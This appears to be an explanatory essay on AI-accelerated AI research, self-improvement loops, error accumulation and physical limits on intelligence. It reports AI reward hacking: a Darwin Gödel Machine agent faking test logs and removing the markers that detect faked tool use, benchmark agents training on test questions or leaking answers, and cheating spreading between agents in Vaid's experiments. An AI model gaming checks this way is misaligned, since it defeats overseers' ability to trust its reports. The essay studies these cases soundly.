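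The amount of code is a more useful measure, and Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how an eightfold increase affects productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the value of their work is proportional to code^0.5 × other work^0.5, then eight times the code with the same amount of other work makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

The overall gain is much the same whether code is a good or poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers shift their time away from coding. In one such case they spend only 17 per cent of their time on it, so AI must have made coding 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times the code. The overall gain is then 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, they spend 95 per cent of their time on it, AI makes coding only 4.2 times as fast, and the overall gain is 3.07.

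The larger doubt is whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an experiment that METR ran in early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.8 leaves about 4.4-fold. From that figure, Kwa's more cautious model, in which AI helps less with the code that matters most, gives a productivity gain of 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers also use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as an interactive diagram of all the tasks in a project.

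Kwa settles on about 2.5, although others at METR disagree. If experiment compute follows its earlier trend, the formula in Tadepalli's first step gives a research speedup of 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7 times. Producing eight times as much code could therefore speed up research by well under a factor of two.

### Asking researchers how much faster they are

Surveys avoid the problem of counting lines of code but depend on people's ability to judge their own speed. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Inexperience with the tools explains part of that result, and AI has improved a great deal since, so there is no reason to expect Anthropic's staff to be slower with AI today. The experiment still shows that people can misjudge whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down.

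A better experiment is now hard to run. When METR repeated the study, 30 to 50 per cent of the developers it surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. This left out the tasks where AI helped most, so METR (2026) concluded that its new estimate was probably too low.

The wording of a survey also matters. METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about how valuable a worker's team or managers would find the work. A researcher might finish a chart ten times as fast with AI even though nobody needed it. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic's survey for its February risk report provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

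In October, Anthropic's staff voted in Slack polls by adding emoji, and on average they said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR called this very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that even an earlier figure of fourfold, taken literally, would require AI to be as useful as letting every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, with meetings and thinking sped up as much as coding. The post judged that very unlikely at the time.

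### Working backwards from the pace of progress

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) nevertheless thinks a speed-up of around tenfold may be right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment. She starts from the doubled pace and considers how much faster researchers would have to be to produce it.

A model's capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. Suppose each used to supply one unit of progress a year. If training compute still supplies one, doubling the total from two units to four requires three from algorithms, so algorithmic progress has to triple. Algorithmic progress depends on both labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays on its old path, tripling algorithmic progress takes nine times (3²) the labour. Cotra then raises this figure to account for diminishing returns,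 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and AI's help has to keep growing to hold the new pace.

Cotra and Tadepalli describe the same company very differently, mainly because they assume different things about experiment compute. The table shows how many times AI would have to multiply each researcher's productivity. It uses Tadepalli's weights of 0.55 and 0.45, attributes the whole gain to AI and the compute bought to go with it, and leaves out diminishing returns.

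| Experiment compute | If algorithmic progress doubled | If it tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on its old path | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Rose as much as researchers' productivity | 2 | 3 |

Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the spring fits the bottom row. The staff's figure of 12 fits the top row better, once the easy ideas have started to run out. Cotra finds the match with the poll surprisingly good, but an emoji poll can't show which row is right.

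### Discoveries that anyone can check

Public records provide evidence that companies haven't redacted. For METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used AI agents to collect records of discoveries in three fields and checked whether the pace changed around January 2026.

They found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply. The developers of OpenSSL, a program that encrypts internet traffic, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics had probably accelerated too, though it is harder to measure. Mathematicians submitted about twice as many papers on combinatorics in July as in January, and AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists.

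In optimisation, the closest of the three to improving AI algorithms, Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in any of the seven long-running records they followed. These included the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard, the speed of commercial optimisation software and the playing strength of the chess program Stockfish. AI had contributed to two of the seven. Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and its developers credit a language model with just one change, which made the program 0.6 per cent faster.

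Cunningham and Rush call this somewhat of a puzzle, since AI does very well on individual optimisation tasks. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But a 52-fold gain is possible only if the original code had a lot of room for improvement. Stockfish has much less, because people have been refining it for more than a decade. A company's main training code is probably somewhere in between.

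Secrecy could also explain the puzzle. A company that finds a better training method has good reason to keep it secret, whereas people who find security flaws usually report them. Anthropic has also limited how much its public model Claude Fable 5 helps build frontier language models, which may slow down outsiders who try to beat the public training record. The flat records therefore don't refute METR's assessment of Anthropic, but they make it risky to assume that AI speeds up every kind of research as much as it speeds up the search for vulnerabilities.

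METR's tests of public models suggest that the skills relevant to AI R&D are improving quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these skills are getting harder to measure.

AI seems weakest at open-ended research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study in which AI agents received the research questions of papers submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published. The agents had to design experiments, run them and draw conclusions, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at the rest. They made poor use of feedback and often continued with an approach that had clearly failed. METR found something similar at Anthropic, where AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most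 important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

Salvaggio traces the difference to training that rewards answers a computer can check. That explains why coding and mathematics improved first, but it doesn't stop AI from speeding up research. A researcher who chooses the question and lets AI do the programming still gets more done, though Amdahl's law limits the gain.

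### Forecasts made from one year of data

METR's assessment led several people to expect automated AI research soon. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz estimates that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research. He also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Salvaggio, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 or earlier.

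The recent record gives some reason to take short forecasts seriously. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months.

But these forecasts extend a trend that is about a year old and comes mostly from one company. If the true speed-up is 1.3, a forecast that assumes 2 gives a date that is much too early. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's finding on bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how far beyond twelve months the finding applies.

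AI progress has also sped up before for reasons that had little to do with AI doing the research. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, apparently because companies had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new method can speed up progress temporarily, so extrapolating from that acceleration would have meant assuming that one invention would keep speeding up progress indefinitely.

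Todd's extrapolation has another weakness. The share of research tasks that AI can do may rise steadily to 90 per cent and then slow, because the remaining tasks need judgement. Salvaggio's example suggests that this is likely for today's systems. It is much less clear for systems a year from now, given how fast AI has learned other skills that seemed to need judgement.

### A doubled pace and a rising pace

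Even if METR's central estimate is right, it describes a faster pace, but self-sustaining acceleration requires a pace that keeps rising while people and chips stay fixed. METR's main analysis compares the average rates before and after October 2025, so it can't show whether the later rate is still rising. Anthropic was also hiring people and adding chips throughout.

A feedback loop too weak to sustain acceleration can still permanently double the pace of progress. Suppose the numbers of researchers and chips keep growing as before, and every 1 per cent improvement in algorithms lets AI do enough extra research to bring another 0.5 per cent. That brings a further 0.25 per cent, then 0.125, and so on, for a total of 2 per cent, so progress settles at twice its old pace. In the Jones model, a loop of strength S eventually multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 1/(1 − S), as long as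 S is below 1.

| Strength of the loop | Eventual pace, compared with no help from AI |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.67 | 3 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | No steady pace; progress keeps accelerating |

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the strength at just under 0.6, well short of the threshold of about 15 per cent more research productivity per index point. The estimated strength would eventually make algorithmic progress nearly 2.5 times as fast. If algorithmic progress at Anthropic has tripled in speed, as in Cotra's argument, and AI is the only reason, the strength is about 0.67. Either value could explain METR's finding without self-sustaining acceleration.

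A loop with a strength above 1 could also explain it, because its pace would pass through 2 on the way up. If Anthropic later stopped adding people and chips, progress would gradually slow down with a loop strength of 0.6 but keep getting faster with a strength above 1.

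## How errors build up when a system improves itself

A system that changes itself can keep a change that makes it worse, and later versions then inherit the fault. The estimates so far leave this out because they count every apparent improvement as real. Whether such faults build up depends mostly on how well the system tests its changes.

Suppose an AI agent's job is to make a company's training code faster. One loop goes like this:

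1. The agent proposes a change to the code.
2. A test measures how fast the new code runs and how good a model it produces.
3. If the score goes up, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it discards it.
4. The agent starts again from the latest version.

The agent might propose a bad change, such as skipping a calculation that matters only for rare inputs. It might also work on the wrong part of the system. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is often hard to tell which component is causing a weakness, and that a gain in one round doesn't guarantee a gain in the next.

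A bad proposal does lasting harm only if the test that should reject it also fails. A short test may miss the rare inputs that would expose the problem, or random variation may make a useless change look good. Even a test that works exactly as written can stop tracking the goal. For example, if an agent meant to speed up code finds a way to stop the timer early, the measured speed improves but the code is no faster. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it was meant to track.

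### How many harmful changes get through

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 changes, 1 per cent of them are harmful, and the tests catch 90 per cent of the harmful ones. Each proposal then has a 0.1 per cent chance of being harmful and passing the tests. The chance that no harmful change passes is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. If the tests catch 99 per cent of the harmful changes, that chance rises to about 90 per cent.

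| Changes proposed | Tests catch 90% | Tests catch 99% | Tests catch 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 | Under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 100,000 | Practically zero | Under 0.01% | 37% |

If an agent proposes ten times as many changes, its tests must miss only a tenth of the share of faults they missed before to keep the overall risk the same. If the agent keeps changing itself forever, a harmful change is certain to get through eventually unless the chance per change falls fast enough that the chances add up to a finite total.

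This arithmetic holds only if tests miss faults independently of one another. In that case, adding a second test that also catches 90 per cent of faults raises the total to 99 per cent. But AI reviewers built on the same model may miss the same faults. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) gave 55 programming tasks to 30 agents built on models from one family. There were some tasks that every agent failed, and 23 that most agents failed. These agents were writing code rather than reviewing it, and they differed only slightly in their instructions. Still, if reviewers overlap in the same way, a second one would catch far fewer additional faults than the arithmetic suggests.

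### When later work repairs the damage

A system can later repair the harmful changes it makes. Suppose each round of 1,000 changes adds one error on average and repairs 20 per cent of the errors already there. The total is 1 after the first round, 1.8 after the second and 2.44 after the third, and it levels off at 5, where each round repairs one error and adds one. In general, the total settles at the number of new errors per round divided by the share repaired, so it neither falls to zero nor grows without limit.

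The result holds only if tests can find every error. If one in ten of the errors that get through is hidden from every test, nobody repairs it. After 100 rounds, the system has about 10 hidden errors and only 4.5 visible ones, and the hidden ones keep accumulating.

Errors can also cause more errors, for example by damaging the tests. If every ten existing errors lead to one more each round, the total settles at 10 instead of 5. If every four existing errors lead to one more, new errors appear faster than they can be repaired, and the total grows without limit. Faster improvement worsens the problem if it means more changes per round without more repair.

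### Proof before every change

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a way to avoid harmful changes. His Gödel machine, first described in 2003, is a program that can rewrite any of its own code, including the code that does the learning. It makes a change only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it is doing. If the proof's assumptions hold, the machine never makes a harmful change.

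A proof is only as good as those assumptions, though. If the utility leaves out something the builders care about, the machine can prove that a change is beneficial when they would call it harmful. The more immediate problem is that nobody can find such proofs for a realistic AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool to a coding agent. An extra tool might seem obviously useful, but one designed for a different set-up may confuse the agent, and only a trial will show whether it helps.

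### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced proof with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and a scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The model stays fixed, and the agent rewrites only the scaffold. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The system uses that agent's test logs to propose a new feature, which the agent adds to its own code. The new version then attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well.

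The archive accepts any new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. A version that looks like a mistake can therefore lead to a better one later. The best agent's ancestors include two that scored worse than their parents.

After 80 iterations, the system solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20 per cent at the start. The other benchmark, Polyglot, covers several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed.

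| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 50% | 38% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| Original agent makes all the changes | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

The original agent could raise the SWE-bench score to 39 per cent without getting better at making changes, so about 11 of the 30 points gained came from self-improvement in the strict sense. The archive mattered more, because without it one bad change made all later changes harder.

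Harmful changes were also far more common than the 1 per cent in the arithmetic above. Only 51.3 per cent of the new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code, so nearly half of the attempts at self-improvement broke this basic skill. These failures did not stop the system because a few short tasks are enough to detect them.

Smaller faults are harder to detect, and so are false gains. The 38 per cent score on Polyglot comes from only 50 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same agent on the full benchmark, it scored 30.7 per cent. The starting agent scored 14 per cent on the small set and 14.2 per cent on the full one, so about a third of the apparent gain disappeared. A drop like this is to be expected after choosing the best of many agents by a noisy score, since the top score usually reflects luck as well as ability.

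The gains didn't always carry over to other models either. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older model used during the search, the changes found on SWE-bench raised its score on that benchmark from 19 to 59.5 per cent, but the changes found on Polyglot raised its Polyglot score by only about one point.

Zhang and colleagues' complete system was still improving when its run ended. In a version where the original agent made all the changes, the gains tapered off quickly. Whether the complete system would keep improving in a longer run is an open question, and a single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The researchers expect the fixed language model to limit how far the system can go.

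### An agent that removed its own alarm

The language model inside the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes wrote a command and its result without running anything. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a case in which the model wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed all the tests. The log became part of the agent's context, so the agent later acted as if the tests had passed.

Zhang and colleagues then asked the system to fix this fault. Their software added markers to the record whenever a tool really ran, and a scoring function used the markers to detect faked tool use. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with honest improvements. Another removed the markers, against its instructions, which disabled the detector without solving the problem. It scored a perfect 2 after only two changes.

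An automatic rule that kept the highest score would have selected the cheat over the honest partial solution. The researchers caught the cheat because they recorded every change and read the record. They had also hidden the scoring function from the agents, and found that cheating was more common when the agents could see it.

Later systems let AI change more of the self-improvement process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also change the procedure they use to make changes. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), judges an agent partly by how productive its descendants are. The Red Queen Gödel Machine also improves the evaluators along with the agents. Its developers call the work preliminary, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). Better evaluators could catch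 more errors, but if agents and evaluators drift in the same direction, scores can rise without real improvement.

### AlphaEvolve and other research loops

The most useful results so far come from systems with tests that are hard to fool. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that keeps a collection of programs. Language models propose changes to the better programs, automatic evaluators run and score the results, and the agent builds on the best of them.

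AlphaEvolve found a way to schedule work that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing power. It also sped up an important calculation in the training of Gemini, the language model it runs on, by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. This is a real but weak self-improvement loop. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in 20 per cent.

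Google guarded against errors in several ways. AlphaEvolve changed only how the training software divided up its calculation, so a bad proposal could slow training but not make the results wrong. Engineers tested the scheduling method on a simulator, then on data that hadn't been used to develop it, and finally measured its effect in the data centres.

People still had to decide what the evaluator should reward. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that users typically supply the evaluator. If a user forgets a condition, a program can violate it while satisfying all the conditions the user wrote down. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the goals and scores before AlphaEvolve reliably found valid solutions.

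Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a smaller loop that became popular in 2026, changes a training script, trains a tiny language model for five minutes, and keeps the change if one measure of prediction quality improves. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on such systems, it kept 20 of roughly 700 changes and cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11 per cent. With so many attempts, some useless changes could pass by luck. If one in 100 did, about 7 of the 20 would be worthless. But the improvements also worked on a model with twice as many layers, which is good evidence that the overall gain was real.

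Less restricted loops did worse. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, AI systems had a day to build a working agent, and only 5 of 39 configurations beat a simple baseline written by a human engineer. One system wrote a program that failed on purpose so that its error messages would reveal the correct answers. In PostTrainBench, where the task was to improve a language model through further training, some agents trained the model on the test questions, and others downloaded a model that someone had already improved. But the agents beat human experts on the one subtask with a clear score that was hard to exploit.

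Chen and colleagues found that, across the research they surveyed, systems improve most where a formal checker can verify their answers and least where they have to judge their own answers. Models that try to correct their reasoning without outside feedback mostly fail, and can make their answers worse.

### Learning from one's own output

A model can also write the text that trains its successor. In 2024, research on "model collapse" drew attention to how rare facts and unusual answers can disappear if each generation learns only from the output of the previous one.

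Suppose a model gives an unusual but correct answer 1 per cent of the time, and its successor learns from a sample of 100 answers. The chance that the sample doesn't include the unusual answer is 0.99^100, again about 37 per cent. If the sample doesn't include it, a successor that only copies the sample will never produce it, and neither will any later generation.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, calculate how much diversity is lost on average when each generation learns only from N answers produced by the previous one. They measure diversity as the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ. Expected diversity falls by a fraction 1/N with each generation, so with 100 answers, half of it is gone after 69 generations. The calculation applies to a simple process of repeated copying and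 doesn't describe neural networks in general.

Later work found that mixing in real data can control the errors under certain conditions, and that keeping earlier data instead of replacing it can prevent the decline. Model collapse is therefore a reason to handle generated data carefully, but it doesn't show that training on such data must fail.

Zenil and colleagues have a more general objection to self-training. A successor trained only to imitate its predecessor can at best become an exact copy. Sampling errors may make the successor different, but nothing in the process makes it better. Improvement needs a signal from outside the model, which can come from people or from sources such as an experiment, a proof checker or the rules of a game.

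To illustrate how much outside data is enough, consider a simple mixture in which each new model combines a share α of a fixed outside source with a share 1 − α of the previous model. Each step then multiplies the remaining difference from the outside source by 1 − α. With α fixed at 10 per cent, about 12 per cent of the original difference remains after 20 generations.

The outside share can even shrink towards zero, as long as the shares from all rounds add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on still remove the difference in the long run, while shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave half of it for ever. Zenil and colleagues use this result to correct the stronger claim that the outside share must stay above some minimum. The calculation assumes a fixed outside source and perfect mixing. With finite samples, the sample size must also grow fast enough to keep random errors small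 compared with the correction.

Even under these assumptions, mixing brings the model closer to the outside source but never past it. Getting past it requires selection. Suppose a model answers 30 per cent of problems correctly, and a checker accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong answers. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 30 correct and 7 wrong. A successor that imitates the accepted answers perfectly would be right 81 per cent of the time, and after another round about 98 per cent.

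The result is very different if the checker always misses the same kind of error. Suppose 5 of the original 100 answers are cheats that always pass, and the checker rejects all the other wrong answers. The successor is right 86 per cent of the time and cheats the other 14. Further rounds change nothing, because the checker accepts everything the model now produces. The model has become much better at the task, but it cheats almost three times as often.

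Zenil and colleagues claim in their title that self-improvement and a singularity are "not near" without methods that build and test explicit models, such as programs or equations. Their argument supports this claim for a model that only imitates text, but it is much weaker for current AI systems, which write programs, run them and learn from the results. Zenil and colleagues themselves say that leading developers have adopted such methods.

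### Why gains shrink on a bounded score

A reliable test with a maximum score creates a different problem. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that if every round of revision raises the expected score, the gains must shrink towards zero. The total gain can't exceed the distance between the starting score and the maximum, and gains that never fell below some fixed positive amount would eventually add up to more than that.

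The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points on SWE-bench in 80 iterations. At that average pace it would reach 100 per cent after about 133 more, so its gains must eventually slow, whatever happens to its underlying ability. The theorem therefore limits progress on a given measure. It limits capability only if capability has a fixed maximum, an assumption the proof does not establish.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also consider a system whose language model stays fixed while its scaffold changes. They assume that the fixed model ultimately limits how far the system can improve, but suggest that new tools can make previously impossible changes possible. If so, gains could speed up for a while before they fade. They propose an experiment to test this but didn't run it. The proof checker Lean verified their algebra, but it can't check whether their assumptions describe real systems.

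The data fit the theorem but don't confirm the explanation. When an agent revised its solutions to the 55 programming tasks, the gains from each extra round shrank towards zero, but the remaining tasks were also harder. The amount of code changed fell steadily from one saved version to the next in 401 real programming sessions, but also in 9,395 sessions from before programmers used AI.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

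Research loops increasingly use many agents that read one another's work, so one agent's errors can spread to others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests. An honest agent could submit a correct solution that failed, or stop and report the fault. In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams whose members could see one another's earlier submissions, 94 per cent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

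Telling agents in one sentence that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests could be enough to start the cheating. When Vaid told this to 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents that had an empty team record and were not told this, 4 cheated.

A rejected cheat can still show other agents how to pass the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats still cheated. The error arithmetic above leaves this out because it is based on the assumption that a rejected change has no further effect.

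Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. When honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three more rounds. Warnings kept it at 12 per cent. In smaller teams, a warning worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. When the warning came after that, 82 per cent of agents still cheated.

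The cheating sometimes carried over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that hadn't seen one. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, close to the rate for agents that hadn't seen a cheat. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

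These experiments show that cheating can spread, but they don't show how often it spreads in a real laboratory. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and about four fifths of the agents used the same OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The models' weights also stayed fixed, so the agents could not pass the habit on through training. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat would have lasting effects if it entered a later model's training data.

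## Limits on intelligence from physics, computation and missing information

Suppose every self-improvement loop succeeded, so that no harmful change got through the tests and every successor was better than its maker. Capability could still stop rising at a ceiling, a level that a given kind of system cannot exceed. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling:

| Ceiling on | Reason for it | What could raise it |
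|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an optimal reasoner needs experiments, can lose an unbalanced game, and may be unable to predict chaotic systems | Nothing |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | The solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars | More matter and energy |
| One kind of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits | A new kind of hardware |
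| One kind of algorithm | The best possible neural network may use its computing power poorly | A new kind of algorithm |
| Training data | Some skills leave little data, especially those people can't put into words | New data |
| The starting system | Flaws in the first AI may stall its successors early | A different starting system |

Only the ceiling on intelligence itself applies to every possible mind. Ord warns that people often assume an intelligence explosion would continue to that ceiling, and so imagine the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. If explosions stop at lower ceilings, two that start from different systems could end at different levels of intelligence.

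### Energy and the speed of light

Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the energy needed for one switching operation in a modern computer at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, about 3,500 times the limit. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts today's logic gates at a thousand to a million times the limit.

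*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) applies the Landauer limit to whole calculations. Chips at the time could perform about 10¹³ arithmetic operations per joule. If each operation erases about ten bits, the Landauer limit allows 3 × 10¹⁹, or three million times as many. But the paper cites an estimate that the current kind of chip can improve only about 200-fold, which would leave it far short of the physical limit. This is partly because chips also spend energy moving data. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), sending one bit across a chip takes about four times as much energy as an arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers, and fetching one bit from memory takes about 33 times as much.

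The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information, so a reversible computer, which could run its calculations backwards, might use less energy. Ordinary computers cannot get down to the limit because, as *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains, any calculation completed in a finite time must use more energy than the limit.

Still, the Landauer limit is far above the brain's estimated computing power. The brain runs on about 20 watts, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026). With that much power, a computer at the limit could perform about 6 × 10²⁰ operations per second, some 60,000 times the 10¹⁶ that *Scenarios and branch points* attributes to the brain. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very rough, but this one would have to be too low by a factor of tens of thousands for the brain to be at the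 limit already.

More energy would raise total computing power further. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips were using 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. If that share grew a hundredfold and solar power on Earth provided 3,000 times as much energy, AI would have 300,000 times as much. Capturing all the Sun's light would add another factor of a billion. If chips also came near the Landauer limit, computing power could rise by about 11 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) on Earth, or 20 with the whole Sun. Burtsev points out that the time needed to build power supplies, cooling and data centres may hold AI back well before any fundamental limit does.

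The speed of light limits how well a large computer can work as a single machine. Light travels about 10 centimetres during one cycle of a chip that runs at three billion cycles per second, so a signal takes at least 10,000 cycles to cross a kilometre-wide data centre. A signal crossing the Earth's orbit takes about 17 minutes. A bigger computer can do more calculations at once, but its distant parts have to wait longer for one another's results. The speed of light also limits expansion beyond the solar system. Light from the nearest star other than the Sun takes over four years to arrive. Ord adds that growth at this scale would be slow, because the volume within reach can grow no faster than the cube of time. Exponential growth in resources therefore could not continue for long.

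### Brute-force search

A problem with n yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ possible combinations, so ten more choices multiply the number of combinations by 1,024. Garey and Johnson's *Computers and Intractability* (1979) uses this growth to show that faster computers help little with checking every combination. If a computer can check every combination of 50 choices in an hour, one a thousand times faster could handle only about 60 choices in the same time. Even the 20 orders of magnitude from better chips and the whole Sun would add only about 66 choices.

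Checking every possible solution is often unnecessary, though. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list. Princeton University's *Intractability* calculates that checking every route through 1,000 cities would be impossible to finish even if every electron in the universe were a supercomputer running for the lifetime of the universe. Yet the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports an exact solution for 85,900 cities. Better algorithms can rule out huge numbers of routes without checking each one.

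Garey and Johnson explain that an exponential running time describes the worst case, and most examples of a problem may be much easier. The simplex method for linear programming, for instance, can take exponential time but usually runs quickly. No one knows how many other problems behave this way. It is also unknown whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is easy to solve, which is the P versus NP problem. If not, some of these problems will remain intractable in the worst case for every ordinary computer, however intelligent its program.

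*Complexity no Bar to AI* also discusses an argument against an intelligence explosion by the writer Ramez Naam, who assumes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. Suppose a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as itself. Given as much time as the team had, that AI could use its doubled ability to design a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, not 70 per cent as intelligent, as Naam calculates. The successor would be 2.8 times as intelligent as the team. The next AI would reach 3.4 times the team's intelligence, and the sequence would level off at 4. Naam's assumption therefore rules out a runaway explosion if every generation gets the same time and starts from scratch, but it still allows AI to become four times as intelligent as its makers.

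AI also doesn't need perfect answers to outperform people. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in the essay, points out that even if P is not equal to NP, robots could defeat humanity with imperfect rules of thumb that are better than ours.

### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If the errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate delay the failure by ten doublings, or about 20 days, and measurements a million times as accurate delay it by only about 40 days. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) treats two days as the longest possible doubling time for large weather systems and finds that errors in current AI weather models double in about 33 to 37 hours. At that rate, measuring a thousand times as accurately gains only about two weeks.

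The true gain could be smaller, because errors at small scales grow faster and spread to larger ones. Meteorologists have long thought this limits useful forecasts of individual weather systems to roughly two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged that limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model. They adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 until each forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. They adjusted 61 forecasts over a longer period, and these still had some skill after 33 days.

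A real forecaster couldn't do this, because it requires knowing the later weather. The adjustments also partly compensated for GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the average reduction in error was never more than 21 per cent. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved its forecasts by about as much. The two-week limit may therefore be too low, but these experiments don't show how far ahead anyone could forecast in practice. If errors took longer to double, each improvement in measurement would also add more days to the forecast, but every further extension of the same length would still require another thousandfold improvement.

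Heninger (2023) gives a simpler example from pinball. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces, and more computing power can't prevent this. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) dispute the common assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power.

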